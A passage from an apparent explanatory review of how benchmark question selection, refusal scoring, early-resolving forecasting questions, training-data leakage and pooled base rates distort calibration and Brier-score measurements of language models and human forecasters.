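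By Scale Labs' standard, a well-calibrated model's average confidence should be close to its accuracy on the benchmark. This is reasonable if the model is told how the designers chose the questions. If Model A is told that Model B failed every question in the set, it should lower its confidence from 90% to 69%. The standard also suits some uses. Someone who turns to a stronger model only when a weaker one fails is asking it a filtered set of questions, so 69% is the relevant number for her. But a model would be wrong to meet this standard if it isn't told about the filtering and its users ask it all sorts of questions.

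Scale Labs also treats the high early errors as strong evidence of hallucination, meaning false answers that a model presents as fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) disagrees, for a reason unrelated to the filter. A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero, and one that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has an error of 100%.

The questions have also changed since the first release. In April 2025 the organisers looked for questions that a model got right with web search and wrong without it, and removed those whose answers were easy to find online. This again selected questions by model performance, this time to the disadvantage of models with search tools. In September 2026 an updated version, HLE-Rolling, replaced some easy questions with harder ones. Because of these changes, a model's calibration error could rise from one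 version to the next even if the model stayed the same. The original filter also let in questions with wrong answer keys, because models were marked wrong on them even when they answered correctly. *HLE-Verified* (2026) measures calibration error before and after correcting these questions.

### SimpleQA

SimpleQA has a milder filter. It consists of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. According to *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), the question writers saw four OpenAI models' answers to each draft question and had to start again with a new one if all four were right. All four models were versions of GPT-4 until near the end of the work, when the weaker GPT-3.5 replaced one of them, which let slightly easier questions through.

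Keeping only the questions that at least one of the four models got wrong distorts measured calibration more when the models tend to fail on the same questions. Suppose each model answers 80% of the draft questions correctly, with 80% confidence in each answer, and their errors are independent. Every question a given model gets wrong stays in the set, but only 49% of those it gets right do, because the other three models all answer the rest correctly. Its accuracy on the final set is then 66%, so it looks overconfident by 14 points despite being perfectly calibrated on the drafts. If all four models failed on exactly the same questions, each would score zero on the final set. The four models are versions of GPT-4 and probably share many errors, so the distortion is likely to be larger than 14 points.

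Wei and colleagues found that all the models they tested for calibration consistently overstated their confidence. The filter alone might explain this, but it would have to be strong. In Chhikara's tests, GPT-4o got 35% of SimpleQA right without answer options, with an average confidence of about 80%. By the odds formula, turning a calibrated 80% into 35% requires the odds to fall from 4 to 0.54, so the filter would have to keep questions GPT-4o got right only about 14% as often as those it got wrong. The question writers would have had to discard 86% of the drafts GPT-4o could answer, which is possible if they usually began with easy questions. A count of the discarded drafts would help settle whether the filter was that strong.

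Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude models, to check whether SimpleQA was hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, against 38.2% for GPT-4o, and they concluded that SimpleQA is probably hard for leading models generally. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined only 1%. On the questions it attempted, Claude was right 44.5% of the time, compared with 38.0% for GPT-4o. Claude may have done better on these because it skipped questions it was unsure of, because the filter was harder on GPT-4o, or both. The check shows that the questions are hard for other models, but it doesn't show how much harder the filter made them.

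One model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did look well calibrated on SimpleQA by a different measure. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and treated the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence. This frequency roughly matched o1-preview's accuracy. The filter probably lowered that accuracy. If it did, the model would look underconfident by the same measure on the unfiltered draft questions, so selecting questions by outcome can hide a calibration error as well as create one.

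### Comparing models on a filtered set

A filtered set is more useful for comparing models than for measuring how overconfident any one of them is. The best comparisons are between models with similar accuracy. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, a model with 46.5% accuracy has a calibration error of 20%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, with 46.4%, has 51%. Accuracy can't explain this difference, so the two must differ in the confidence they state. Similarly, if a new version of a model has the same accuracy as the old one but a calibration error 30 points lower, its confidence estimates have improved, at least on questions of this kind.

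But a filter doesn't affect every model equally. Model C, from a different company, also gave 90% confidence on all 1,000 original questions and got 900 right, as A did. B failed on only 50 of the 100 questions that C got wrong, so C got the other 210 of B's 260 failures right. On the filtered set, C therefore gets 81% right and looks overconfident by 9 points, compared with 21 for A. The two were equally well calibrated on the full set, and A looks worse only because it shares more of B's mistakes.

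Comparisons between a filter model, or a close relative of one, and an unrelated new model call for caution, because part of the new model's advantage may be that nobody removed the questions it could answer.

### Question writers as a filter

A person can filter questions without testing them on anybody. A quiz writer is unlikely to ask whether Rome or Oslo is further north, but might well ask about Rome and New York, because New York's colder winters wrongly suggest that it is further north. In the formula, a question is more likely to be included if the usual way of working it out leads to a mistake.

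In 1991 Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting argued that people had seemed overconfident in so many experiments because of how the questions were selected. They gave German students two sets of questions. One came from the general-knowledge items psychologists had been using, and the other asked which of two German cities was larger, with the cities drawn at random from all the large ones. The students' overconfidence was about 14 points on the general-knowledge questions and about zero on the cities. Peter Juslin reported a similar result in 1994, finding overconfidence on questions that people had picked as good tests of knowledge and hardly any on questions drawn at random.

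Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky objected in 1992 that the random questions were also easier. The students got far more of the city questions right, and the hard-easy effect alone would then reduce overconfidence. Griffin and Tversky drew pairs of American states at random and still found overconfidence on some topics, such as which state had the higher rate of high-school graduation, where people did little better than guessing. Because the pairs were drawn at random, bias in choosing them could not explain this overconfidence.

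A 2000 review by Juslin, Winman and Olsson found that, across many studies, selected questions produced more overconfidence than random ones, and that the difference in difficulty did not fully account for it. In 1999, Joshua Klayman and colleagues had drawn questions at random from a range of subjects. People showed little overall overconfidence when they chose between two answers, though it varied by subject. They were very overconfident when they had to give a range that they were, say, 90% sure contained the right number.

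Selection therefore explains much of the overconfidence in the classic two-option studies, but some remains, and it varies with the subject and the form of the question. The problem is more extreme in language-model benchmarks. The people who wrote the psychologists' questions could only guess which ones people would get wrong, while contributors to Humanity's Last Exam could see the models' answers and had a chance at $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions. But a benchmark's designers can also record each model's answers and confidence on the questions they reject, which would let anyone calculate the model's calibration on all the submissions.

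### Refusals and unreadable answers

Questions also drop out after a test has begun. A model sometimes refuses to answer or gives a reply that the scoring program can't read, and the researchers have to decide what to do with the question.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues count such a reply as a random choice among the four options with 25% confidence. They don't drop it, because that would flatter the models that refuse most often on difficult questions. SimpleQA gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer 75% of the questions. It got 5.1% of the full set right, but 20.6% of the ones it attempted.

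Their rule scores each refusal as a random guess at 25%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.1875 and no expected overconfidence, so a refusal counts as a perfectly calibrated answer. Five of the fifteen models scored worse than 0.1875 overall and would improve their scores by refusing more often. Most refusals were on the questions about specific words in well-known books, and most of those refusals were about copyright, which has nothing to do with how sure the model was.

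The grading instructions for Humanity's Last Exam instead count a missing confidence figure as 100%. Suppose a model refuses a quarter of the questions, states 80% confidence on the rest and gets 60% of those right. Its measured overconfidence is 20 points if researchers drop the refusals, 15 points if they count them as random guesses with 25% confidence and 25% accuracy, and 40 points if they count them as wrong answers with 100% confidence.

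Michael and colleagues dropped replies that they couldn't read or that gave every option zero confidence. They also dropped 54 replies in which the model hedged with words like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because their preregistered plan had no rule for scoring them. That was defensible, but it removed answers in which the models had openly expressed doubt.

The law-school logic set shrank to 86 questions because only those with a usable reply from all eleven models were kept. If the failures were unrelated, about 9% unusable replies per model would be enough to shrink the set that much. The filter removed 63% of the logic questions but only 0.5% of the easy science trivia. Difficulty is one possible reason, but logic puzzles also need longer replies, with more room for something to go wrong, and the true-or-false trivia lost 23%. Still, if harder puzzles caused more of the failures, this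 filter has the opposite effect to the one in Humanity's Last Exam, because removing questions that some model failed on makes the other models look less overconfident. Also scoring each model on all of its own readable replies would show whether this matters.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Weather and economic forecasters face the same problem when people judge them only after a disaster. An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter over the lack of a warning. The scientists won their appeal. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) use the case in *Forecaster's Dilemma* to show how public attention falls on forecasts of extreme events that happened. If nobody checks the forecasts for quiet days, forecasters can do well by always predicting disaster.

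By the selection formula, if a set of yes-or-no forecasts keeps only the events that happened, the share of true outcomes is 100% at every $p$. Any forecast below 100% then looks too low, and a forecaster gets the best possible Brier score by saying 100% every time. The opposite holds for the models used to filter Humanity's Last Exam, which can score best on it by stating 0% confidence in every answer.

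Lerch and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a simulation in which the right forecast is known. The quantity to predict, $Y$, is the sum of a part that a skilled forecaster can foresee and a larger part that nobody can:

$$Y \mid \mu \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \tfrac{2}{3}), \qquad \mu \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \tfrac{1}{3})$$

The perfect forecaster knows $\mu$ and predicts it. The "extremist" also knows $\mu$ but always adds 2.5. A third forecaster knows nothing about the day in question and always predicts the long-run average of zero. These were their mean squared errors over 10,000 cases, and over only the cases in the top 5% of outcomes:

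| Forecaster | All cases | Top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Long-run average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

Over all cases the extremist's error is ten times the perfect forecaster's, but on extreme outcomes the extremist has the smaller error. An outcome of 2, for example, usually comes from a modest $\mu$ and a good deal of luck. Nobody could have foreseen the luck, so the perfect forecaster has made no mistake on those days. Even so, the perfect forecast averages 0.67, which is too low by 1.33, while the extremist's averages 3.17, which is too high by only 1.17.

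The effect weakens as events become more predictable. When Lerch and colleagues made $\mu$ account for nearly all of the variation, the perfect forecaster scored best on the extreme cases too. So the effect is strongest for events such as earthquakes and financial crises, where even the best forecasts are uncertain.

*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries by midday, after which everyone asks whether the sales forecast was any good. On such days, a calibrated forecast will look too low on average. A forecaster who knows that people check forecasts only on these days has a reason to predict higher sales than they expect.

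Lerch and colleagues also describe a general rule for how far to exaggerate. If a proper score counts only some outcomes, or weights them differently, the forecaster's best strategy is to multiply her true probabilities by those weights and rescale them to add up to 1. With two outcomes, this is the same as the selection formula. Model A would get its best Brier score on the filtered questions by stating 69% instead of 90%, which would improve its score from 0.256 to 0.213. On the original 1,000 questions, the same change would worsen its score from 0.090 to 0.133. A developer who adjusts a model's confidence to do well on a filtered benchmark may therefore make the model worse for ordinary users.

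Sorting by the forecast does not cause this problem. To check how well a forecaster handles floods, someone can take all the days on which she gave a high chance of flooding and count how many had floods. That would expose the false alarms, though it would miss the floods to which she gave a low chance.

Another remedy is to score every case but give more weight to the part of the scale that matters. For a forecast that gives a full range of probabilities, Lerch and colleagues use

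$$\text{twCRPS}(F, y) = \int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z) - \mathbb{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome will be $z$ or lower, and the second term is 1 if the outcome was $z$ or lower and 0 otherwise. The score adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold $z$, with weights $w(z)$. Setting the weight to 1 above the extreme threshold and 0 below it puts all the emphasis on extremes. Because the weights depend on the threshold and not on what happened, a false alarm on a quiet day still worsens the score. In the simulation, this score again put the perfect forecaster first, with 0.018 against 0.575 for the extremist. It barely separated the perfect forecaster from the one who always relied on the long-run average, which scored 0.019. In further simulations, Lerch and colleagues found that ordinary unweighted scores, applied to all the cases, were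 generally at least as good at picking out the better forecaster.

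## How forecasting questions chosen after the event mislead

Nobody can score a forecast until the answer is known, so a test of forecasting contains only questions that have already resolved. If "yes" answers arrive sooner than "no" answers, or attract more attention, that is enough to select questions by their outcome, even if nobody meant to filter them.

Ideally, researchers would ask a model about events that have not happened yet, record its probabilities and wait for the outcomes. AI developers rarely have time for this. A question about next year's inflation takes a year to score, and by then a newer model has often replaced the one that answered it. Models tested in different months also face different questions. Many researchers therefore use a backtest, in which they choose a past date, ask the model about events after that date and score the answers immediately.

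A model tested on past events is meant to know nothing after a cutoff date, but whoever picks the questions knows what happened later. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, compare this to a time traveller from 2035 who asks you whether humanity will find alien life before 2040 and offers to grade your answer immediately. The answer must be "yes", because in 2035 nobody could yet know that it was "no".

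### Questions that could not have resolved "no" yet

Suppose 100 questions each ask whether some event will happen within a year. Each event has a 30% chance, spread evenly over the year, and a forecaster correctly says 30% every time. After four months, about 10 of the events have happened, and those 10 questions have resolved "yes". The other 90 stay open, because a question can only resolve "no" at the end of the year.

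Anyone who collects the resolved questions at this point will find that events given a 30% chance happened every time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.49 on these questions but would be 0.21 over the whole year. Someone who answered 90% to every question would score 0.01 now and 0.57 at the end of the year. In the selection formula from the previous section, the set includes a third of the "yes" questions and none of the "no" questions.

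Real collections also include questions whose deadlines have passed, which weakens the effect. If the researcher adds 100 similar questions from the year before, 40 of the 110 resolved questions (36%) are "yes", and the forecasts look 6 points too low.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew the true probability of each. The forecaster's probabilities still looked too low at every check made before all the deadlines had passed. Lehmann then examined the 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions available from the forecasting site Metaculus in August 2024. Only 35 had deadlines still to come, such as whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency of "yes" by 1.47 percentage points for a given forecast. Metaculus corrects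 its public track record for this bias.

The distortion is worse when most deadlines are far away. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published earthquake probabilities for California covering the next 30 years. In 2019 a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, in an area where the survey had given less than a 10% chance of one above 6.7. The areas that have stayed quiet can't count as "no" until 2038, so scoring the forecasts before then would include the apparent miss at Ridgecrest but leave out those areas.

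A question can also resolve early to "no" if it asks whether something will last. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a researcher backtesting in 2025 might include it. A "yes" could not be confirmed before 2026, so a model that knows it is 2025 can work out the answer without knowing anything about her health.

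Early resolution can therefore make a calibrated forecaster who takes the questions at face value look miscalibrated. It can also make a model look better than it would in real use, if the model realises it is in a backtest and deduces some of the answers from that.

Sorting questions by how long they took to resolve distorts measured calibration even if the analyst waits for every deadline, and *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns against it. In the example, the 30 questions that resolved early are all "yes" and the 70 that ran to the deadline are all "no". The 30% forecasts therefore look 70 points too low in the first group and 30 points too high in the second, although they were right overall. Sorting by the time left until the deadline when the forecast was made avoids this.

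### Live benchmarks with open questions

A live benchmark includes only questions about future events, so its designers can't choose questions based on their outcomes. Questions that resolve early can still distort the scores if the designers publish scores while other questions are open.

ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, draws half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and half from data series such as share prices. The data questions resolve on fixed dates, but the market questions can resolve early. In July 2024, a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, answered 90 of the market questions. According to Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026), only 57 had resolved two years later.

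ForecastBench waits 50 days before it ranks a new model, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The wait makes the scores steadier but wouldn't remove this bias. Fifty days into the example above, about four of the 100 questions would have resolved, all "yes".

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the original design, which also scores open market questions, using the previous day's crowd forecast in place of the outcome. In the example, a well-informed crowd would put each of the 90 open questions at 22% after four months. Averaging these with the 10 questions that resolved "yes" gives about 30%, so the calibrated forecaster looks calibrated again.

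Scoring open questions against the crowd's forecast gives a flattering score to a forecaster with many of them. A 30% forecast scores 0.006 against a crowd forecast of 22%, but about 0.18 on average against the eventual outcomes. Paleka and colleagues also point out that a model can look up the crowd's forecast and copy it.

Even fixed resolution dates don't make the first results representative. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the questions resolved so far are disproportionately those with the shortest horizons. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a ForecastBench leaderboard that uses only data questions. By mid-April, three of them had fallen below. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, attributes the change to noise in a small sample. A shift in the mix of horizons might also have contributed. Early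 "yes" answers can't have contributed, because data questions don't resolve early.

### Questions written from news reports

Forecasting sites produce a limited number of usable questions, so some researchers have a language model write more from news articles published after the backtest date. Each article supplies both the question and the answer.

Questions drawn from the news overrepresent events that happened. A newspaper reports that schools in Nevada are closing this week, but not that schools in Washington are staying open. By the selection formula, if an event is five times as likely to become a question when it happens as when it doesn't, questions about events with a 10% chance will resolve "yes" 36% of the time, and a calibrated forecaster who answers 10% will look far too cautious.

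Question sets written from the news after the event miss some outcomes because the coverage stops. Paleka and colleagues imagine a company that shuts down in early 2025. In 2024 it would have been reasonable to ask about its revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and the correct answer would be zero. Few journalists write about the revenue of a company that no longer exists, so someone writing questions from the news is unlikely to ask. The set will contain too few such failures, and a forecaster who gave them a realistic probability will look too pessimistic.

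*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) introduces a newer set of news-based questions. It adds a step in which a language model looks only for direct mentions of the answer in each question's background and resolution rules, and rewrites the passages that contain them. This step removes the most obvious giveaways, but each question still exists only because somebody reported the event.

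### Questions too specific to have been asked beforehand

Paleka and colleagues take their examples from Daily Oracle, a benchmark that Dai, Teehan and Ren built from daily news. One question is whether somebody will discover a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Another is whether a recall of apple juice will grow to 133,500 cases. Nobody would have thought to ask either question in advance. The details come from the report of the event, and they suggest that the answer is "yes".

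A sensible forecaster who didn't know where the question came from would put the chance of a body in that particular place well below 1%, while one who did know would answer "yes" with some confidence. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the questions in Daily Oracle are ones nobody would have asked beforehand, though they call this judgement subjective.

Daily Oracle partly addresses the bias towards "yes" by adding versions of questions altered to have the opposite answer. This evens out the "yes" and "no" answers but doesn't make the questions realistic. Suppose half the questions in a set describe oddly specific events that happened and half describe equally specific events that did not. A forecaster who gives each event a 1% chance will have a Brier score of 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Yet 1% might be perfectly calibrated across all the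 equally specific events that anyone could have asked about.

### How often questions give away the answer

Paleka and colleagues checked several published datasets for these problems. One, from Halawi and colleagues (2024), contained questions that had resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. At least 3.8% of its questions had resolved early, so anyone who knew when they had resolved could answer them without forecasting. In another dataset, from Tao and colleagues (2025), at least 10% of the questions were trivial for anyone who knew that they had resolved by August 2024.

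Even these small percentages can matter, because the differences between good forecasters are also small. Suppose a model would normally average a Brier score of 0.20 on the affected questions but instead gets them all right with complete certainty. Its overall score improves by about 0.008 if those questions make up 3.8% of the set and by 0.02 if they make up 10%. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues put the gap between superforecasters and the best language model on ForecastBench at 0.02.

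Paleka and colleagues measured how much a weak model could learn from the wording of Daily Oracle's questions alone. They trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, on earlier questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any news articles. They balanced the yes-or-no questions so that always giving the same answer would score 50%. They report over 80% accuracy on these in the main text and, in the appendix, up to 80% on Daily Oracle's four-option questions, where guessing would score 25%. Accuracy was still 55% on new four-option questions that they generated with a more recent model and better prompts.

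Some of this accuracy might be legitimate, because a classifier can learn that certain kinds of event are common. But the same method was only 55% accurate on questions from Metaculus and 59% on those from Manifold, another forecasting site. People on those sites tend to ask about things they find uncertain, which would also make their questions harder to guess, so the difference in accuracy doesn't directly measure leakage.

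Paleka and colleagues concede they have no proof that published results would fall if these problems were fixed. A dataset can contain giveaways that a particular model never uses. If all the models benefit equally, their ranking may not change, although some may benefit more than others. The audit gives reason to distrust absolute scores on these datasets, but it doesn't measure how wrong those scores are.

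### Leakage-adjusted scores

Even a well-chosen question is useless for a backtest if the outcome was in the model's training data. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) try to measure how much this leakage improves a model's score. The usual check is whether the model does better on events from before its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. They ran a version of this check on five leading models, using only ForecastBench questions that had resolved after each model's cutoff, so none of the outcomes could have leaked. Four of the five still did noticeably better on the older half of the questions, because a model legitimately has more information about the world near its cutoff, and that information is less useful for predicting later events.

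They prove that a model's forecasts and the outcomes can't separate this effect from leakage, however many questions there are. One solution is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, but memorised outcomes stop abruptly. The other is to compare the model with a control that has seen none of the outcomes:

$$B = \Delta_{\text{model}} - \Delta_{\text{control}}, \qquad \text{adjusted Brier} = \text{measured Brier} + B$$

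Here $\Delta$ is how much the Brier score rises from questions before the cutoff to questions after it, and $B$ is the estimated benefit from leakage. If the model's score rises from 0.12 to 0.18 and the control's from 0.15 to 0.19, then $B$ is 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, and the model's adjusted score on the older questions is 0.14. This adjustment works only if the legitimate knowledge of both models fades at the same rate.

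Even a faint trace of an event's outcome in a model's training data can substantially improve its score. Suppose a model would have forecast 30% for an event that then happened, but such a trace moves its forecast halfway to certainty, to 65%. Its Brier score drops from 0.49 to 0.12, three-quarters of the improvement it would get from knowing the outcome. The improvement is largest for surprising outcomes, where the forecast without the trace would have been furthest off.

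To validate the method, Zhang and Stadie planted leaks. They trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that articles about 988 forecasting questions stated the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. The number of articles per question varied at random from 0 to 64. The copy trained on the outcomes had no advantage on questions with no articles, but its advantage rose steadily with the number of articles, reaching 0.063 Brier points at 64.

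The expected jump at the cutoff also appeared, but at 0.052 it was about twice the true average benefit of 0.024. This was partly because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no". The copy trained on them became more likely to predict "no" in general, which made it worse on later questions and increased the jump. A jump can therefore be evidence of a leak even when its size is the wrong correction.

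Five real models seemed to show leakage because they looked better before the test date than after it, but none had a significant advantage left once Zhang and Stadie subtracted the control's change. In a separate test, they compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that related models had made in real time and found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff. They treat this jump as a sign of leakage near that date and do not use it to correct the model's overall score.

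The tests that found no leak could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.10 or larger, so they could easily have missed an effect of 0.02. The adjustment also doesn't correct for badly chosen questions. If a question could only have resolved "yes", a model with no memory of the event can infer the answer from the question itself, and so can the control model.

### Keeping only questions whose deadlines have passed

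Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if every possible answer could be confirmed by the time of the test. A question with a deadline therefore qualifies only after the deadline has passed, even if it resolved earlier. The Kabul question fails this rule in a test run in August 2024 and passes it in one run after September 2026. When Lehmann applied the rule to the simulated forecaster, the bias disappeared.

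The rule doesn't fix questions written with knowledge of the outcome. To avoid that problem, question writers have to work from what was known beforehand. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) uses recent news to write questions about events still to come. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* writes questions for past dates, using calendars of scheduled announcements published before the forecast date. One question is whether British economic growth in the second quarter of 2026 will exceed the 0.6% first reported for the first quarter. A fixed rule sets that threshold from earlier figures, so nobody can adjust it to suit the result. However, some questions in the first release were written with the outcomes visible.

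The deadline rule also excludes questions, especially long-range ones. A backtest can use only events after the model's training cutoff, so a one-year question qualifies only if the cutoff was more than a year ago. Paleka and colleagues found that cutoffs are moving closer to release dates and that new models are being released faster, which leaves a shorter period from which to take questions. The remaining questions are mostly short-range, and good calibration on them may not carry over to forecasts a year or more ahead.

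Asking when an event will happen, instead of only whether it will, avoids some of this loss. In the example of the 100 questions, a forecaster who had also given a 10% chance for the first four months could be checked after four months against all 100 answers, 10 "yes" and 90 "no". *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows how to score such forecasts for Australia's weather service, whose flood forecasts cover the next seven days. The method scores the forecast probabilities only up to a fixed time limit, and still counts events that haven't happened by then. It works for a forecast of the median time to a flood but not for the mean, which depends on what happens after the limit.

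In ForecastBench, forecasters answer each data question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead, and give a single probability for each market question.

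## How base rates and the pooling of unlike questions change the scores

Even if nobody has selected questions by their outcome, a forecaster's Brier score depends on how often the answer is "yes". Someone who knows only the base rate and forecasts it every time scores 0.25 if half the events happen and 0.0475 if 5% of them do. The second score is about five times better, although the forecaster knows nothing about the individual questions in either case. Raw Brier scores from sets with different base rates are therefore not comparable.

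### Murphy's decomposition

Allan Murphy's decomposition, which the first section mentioned, also separates out the effect of the base rate. In *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), he splits the Brier score into three terms:

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} n_k (p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k} n_k (o_k - b)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

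The forecasts must first be grouped by stated probability. Group $k$ contains $n_k$ forecasts with probability $p_k$, and the event happened in a fraction $o_k$ of them. The base rate of the whole set is $b$.

The reliability term measures miscalibration, so despite its name, lower is better and zero is perfect. Like ECE, it tends to be too high on small samples. Murphy's resolution term lowers the Brier score. It is larger when the groups have very different outcomes, which means the forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. The uncertainty term is the same for everyone who answers the same questions and equals the score for always stating the base rate.

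Suppose half the events in a set happen. A forecaster gives half of them a 90% chance, and 80% of those happen. She gives the rest a 10% chance, and 20% of those happen. Her reliability term is 0.01, her resolution term is 0.09 and the uncertainty term is 0.25, so her Brier score is 0.01 − 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.17. If she says 80% and 20% in future, her score will improve to 0.16. To do better, she would have to know more about the events. According to the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert, a statistical correction can always fix reliability but cannot improve resolution.

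### The Brier skill score

A skill score measures how much better a forecast is than some simple reference. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines it as the gain in accuracy as a proportion of the total possible gain. A perfect Brier score is zero, so the Brier skill score is

$$\text{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\text{BS}_{\text{ref}}}$$

The skill score usually compares a forecaster with one who always states the base rate $b$, which earns a Brier score of $b(1-b)$. It then equals Murphy's resolution term minus the reliability term, divided by the uncertainty term. Always stating the base rate gets zero, perfect forecasts get 1, and forecasts worse than the base rate get a negative score.

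The forecaster with a Brier score of 0.17 has a skill score of 0.32, because the reference Brier score is 0.25. On a set where only 5% of events happen, the same Brier score would give a skill score of about −2.6.

### The papal election

Good calibration doesn't require skill. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a papal election in which any of 100 cardinals could win, with one question about each. One forecaster gives every cardinal a 1% chance. Exactly one of them becomes pope, so she is perfectly calibrated whoever wins. A second forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. His 10% forecasts come true 20% of the time and his 0.5% forecasts never do, so he is worse calibrated, but he has the better Brier score.

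| | 1% for everyone | Five front-runners |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability term | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Murphy's resolution term | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Uncertainty term | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| Brier skill score | 0 | 0.14 |

The second forecaster may not be miscalibrated. He gave the front-runners a combined chance of 50%. In a single election, 20% of his 10% forecasts come true if a front-runner wins and none do if an outsider wins, so he can't appear calibrated. If front-runners won half of a long series of such elections, his forecasts would be almost perfectly calibrated. His Brier score would be 0.0104 whenever an outsider won, but it would average 0.0095 over the series, better than the first forecaster's 0.0099.

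A language model with a low ECE could be like either of these forecasters. The skill score helps tell them apart, as long as the reference forecast is sensible.

### How pooling creates skill

A single base rate is a poor reference for a set that combines groups with different base rates. *Measuring forecast skill* (Hamill and Juras, 2006) describes a hypothetical planet with two small islands where the weather is impossible to predict. A forecaster can do no better than state how often an event happens on each island. A skill score should give these forecasts a zero.

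Suppose the temperature passes some threshold on 90% of days on one island and 10% of days on the other. A forecaster who states the local rate has a Brier score of 0.09 on both, which is exactly the local reference, so her skill on each island is zero. If someone pools the islands, the base rate becomes 50% and the reference becomes 0.25. Her skill score is now

$$1 - \frac{0.09}{0.25} = 0.64$$

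Hamill and Juras simulated 40,000 days of random weather on each island and found that the pooled skill score rose as they made the two climates more different. Pooling also inflates ranking measures. In the 90% and 10% example, AUROC is 0.50 on each island and 0.90 for the pooled data.

Whether the 0.64 is misleading depends on who is reading it. The forecaster's knowledge would help a visitor who can't tell the islands apart, but her forecasts are useless to the islanders, who already know their own climate.

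Pooling also makes it harder to see which of two forecasters is better. If a rival cut the error on each island from 0.09 to 0.06, his local skill would be 0.33 and hers would still be zero. Their pooled scores would be 0.76 and 0.64, so pooling would shrink the gap between them from 0.33 to 0.12.

Hamill and Juras found a similar effect in real forecasts of whether more than 5 mm of rain would fall in a day, covering the mainland United States in January and February from 1979 to 2003. They scored these yes-or-no forecasts with the equitable threat score, which gives random guesses 0 and perfect forecasts 1. The score was about 0.415 when they pooled all the locations. It was about 0.28 when they sorted the locations into six groups by how often such rain fell there and averaged the groups' scores, weighted by group size.

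### Choosing a reference for a mixed set

The two obvious corrections can rank forecasters differently. One keeps a single skill score but calculates the reference from each group's own base rate. The other calculates a separate skill score for each group and averages the scores.

In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half the questions have a base rate of 50% and half have a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts the 5% questions perfectly but only states the base rate for the 50% questions. A second states the base rate for the 5% questions but improves on it for the 50% questions, where its Brier score is 0.15 instead of 0.25.

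| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill against one pooled base rate | Skill against each group's base rate | Average of the two groups' skill scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States each group's base rate | 0.149 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Perfect on rare events | 0.125 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Better on 50% events | 0.099 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Both repairs correctly give zero to the forecaster who only knows the base rates. But the second forecaster scores higher than the first under the first repair and lower under the other. Perfect foresight about rare events can lower the Brier score by at most 0.0475 per question, so it has little effect on any average of Brier scores. Averaging the groups' skill scores gives both kinds of question equal weight. That is better for someone who cares about rare disasters, but in a small group one unexpected outcome can change the result a lot.

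Small groups also give the reference an unfair advantage if analysts take each group's base rate from the outcomes they are scoring, because no forecaster could have known those exact rates in advance. Hamill and Juras recommend estimating the rates from separate data where possible. They also suggest choosing events with the same base rate everywhere, such as whether the temperature will exceed each island's own median. Whatever the method, they advise checking, before scoring anyone else, that a forecaster who only states the base rates gets a zero.

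### How pooling hides miscalibration

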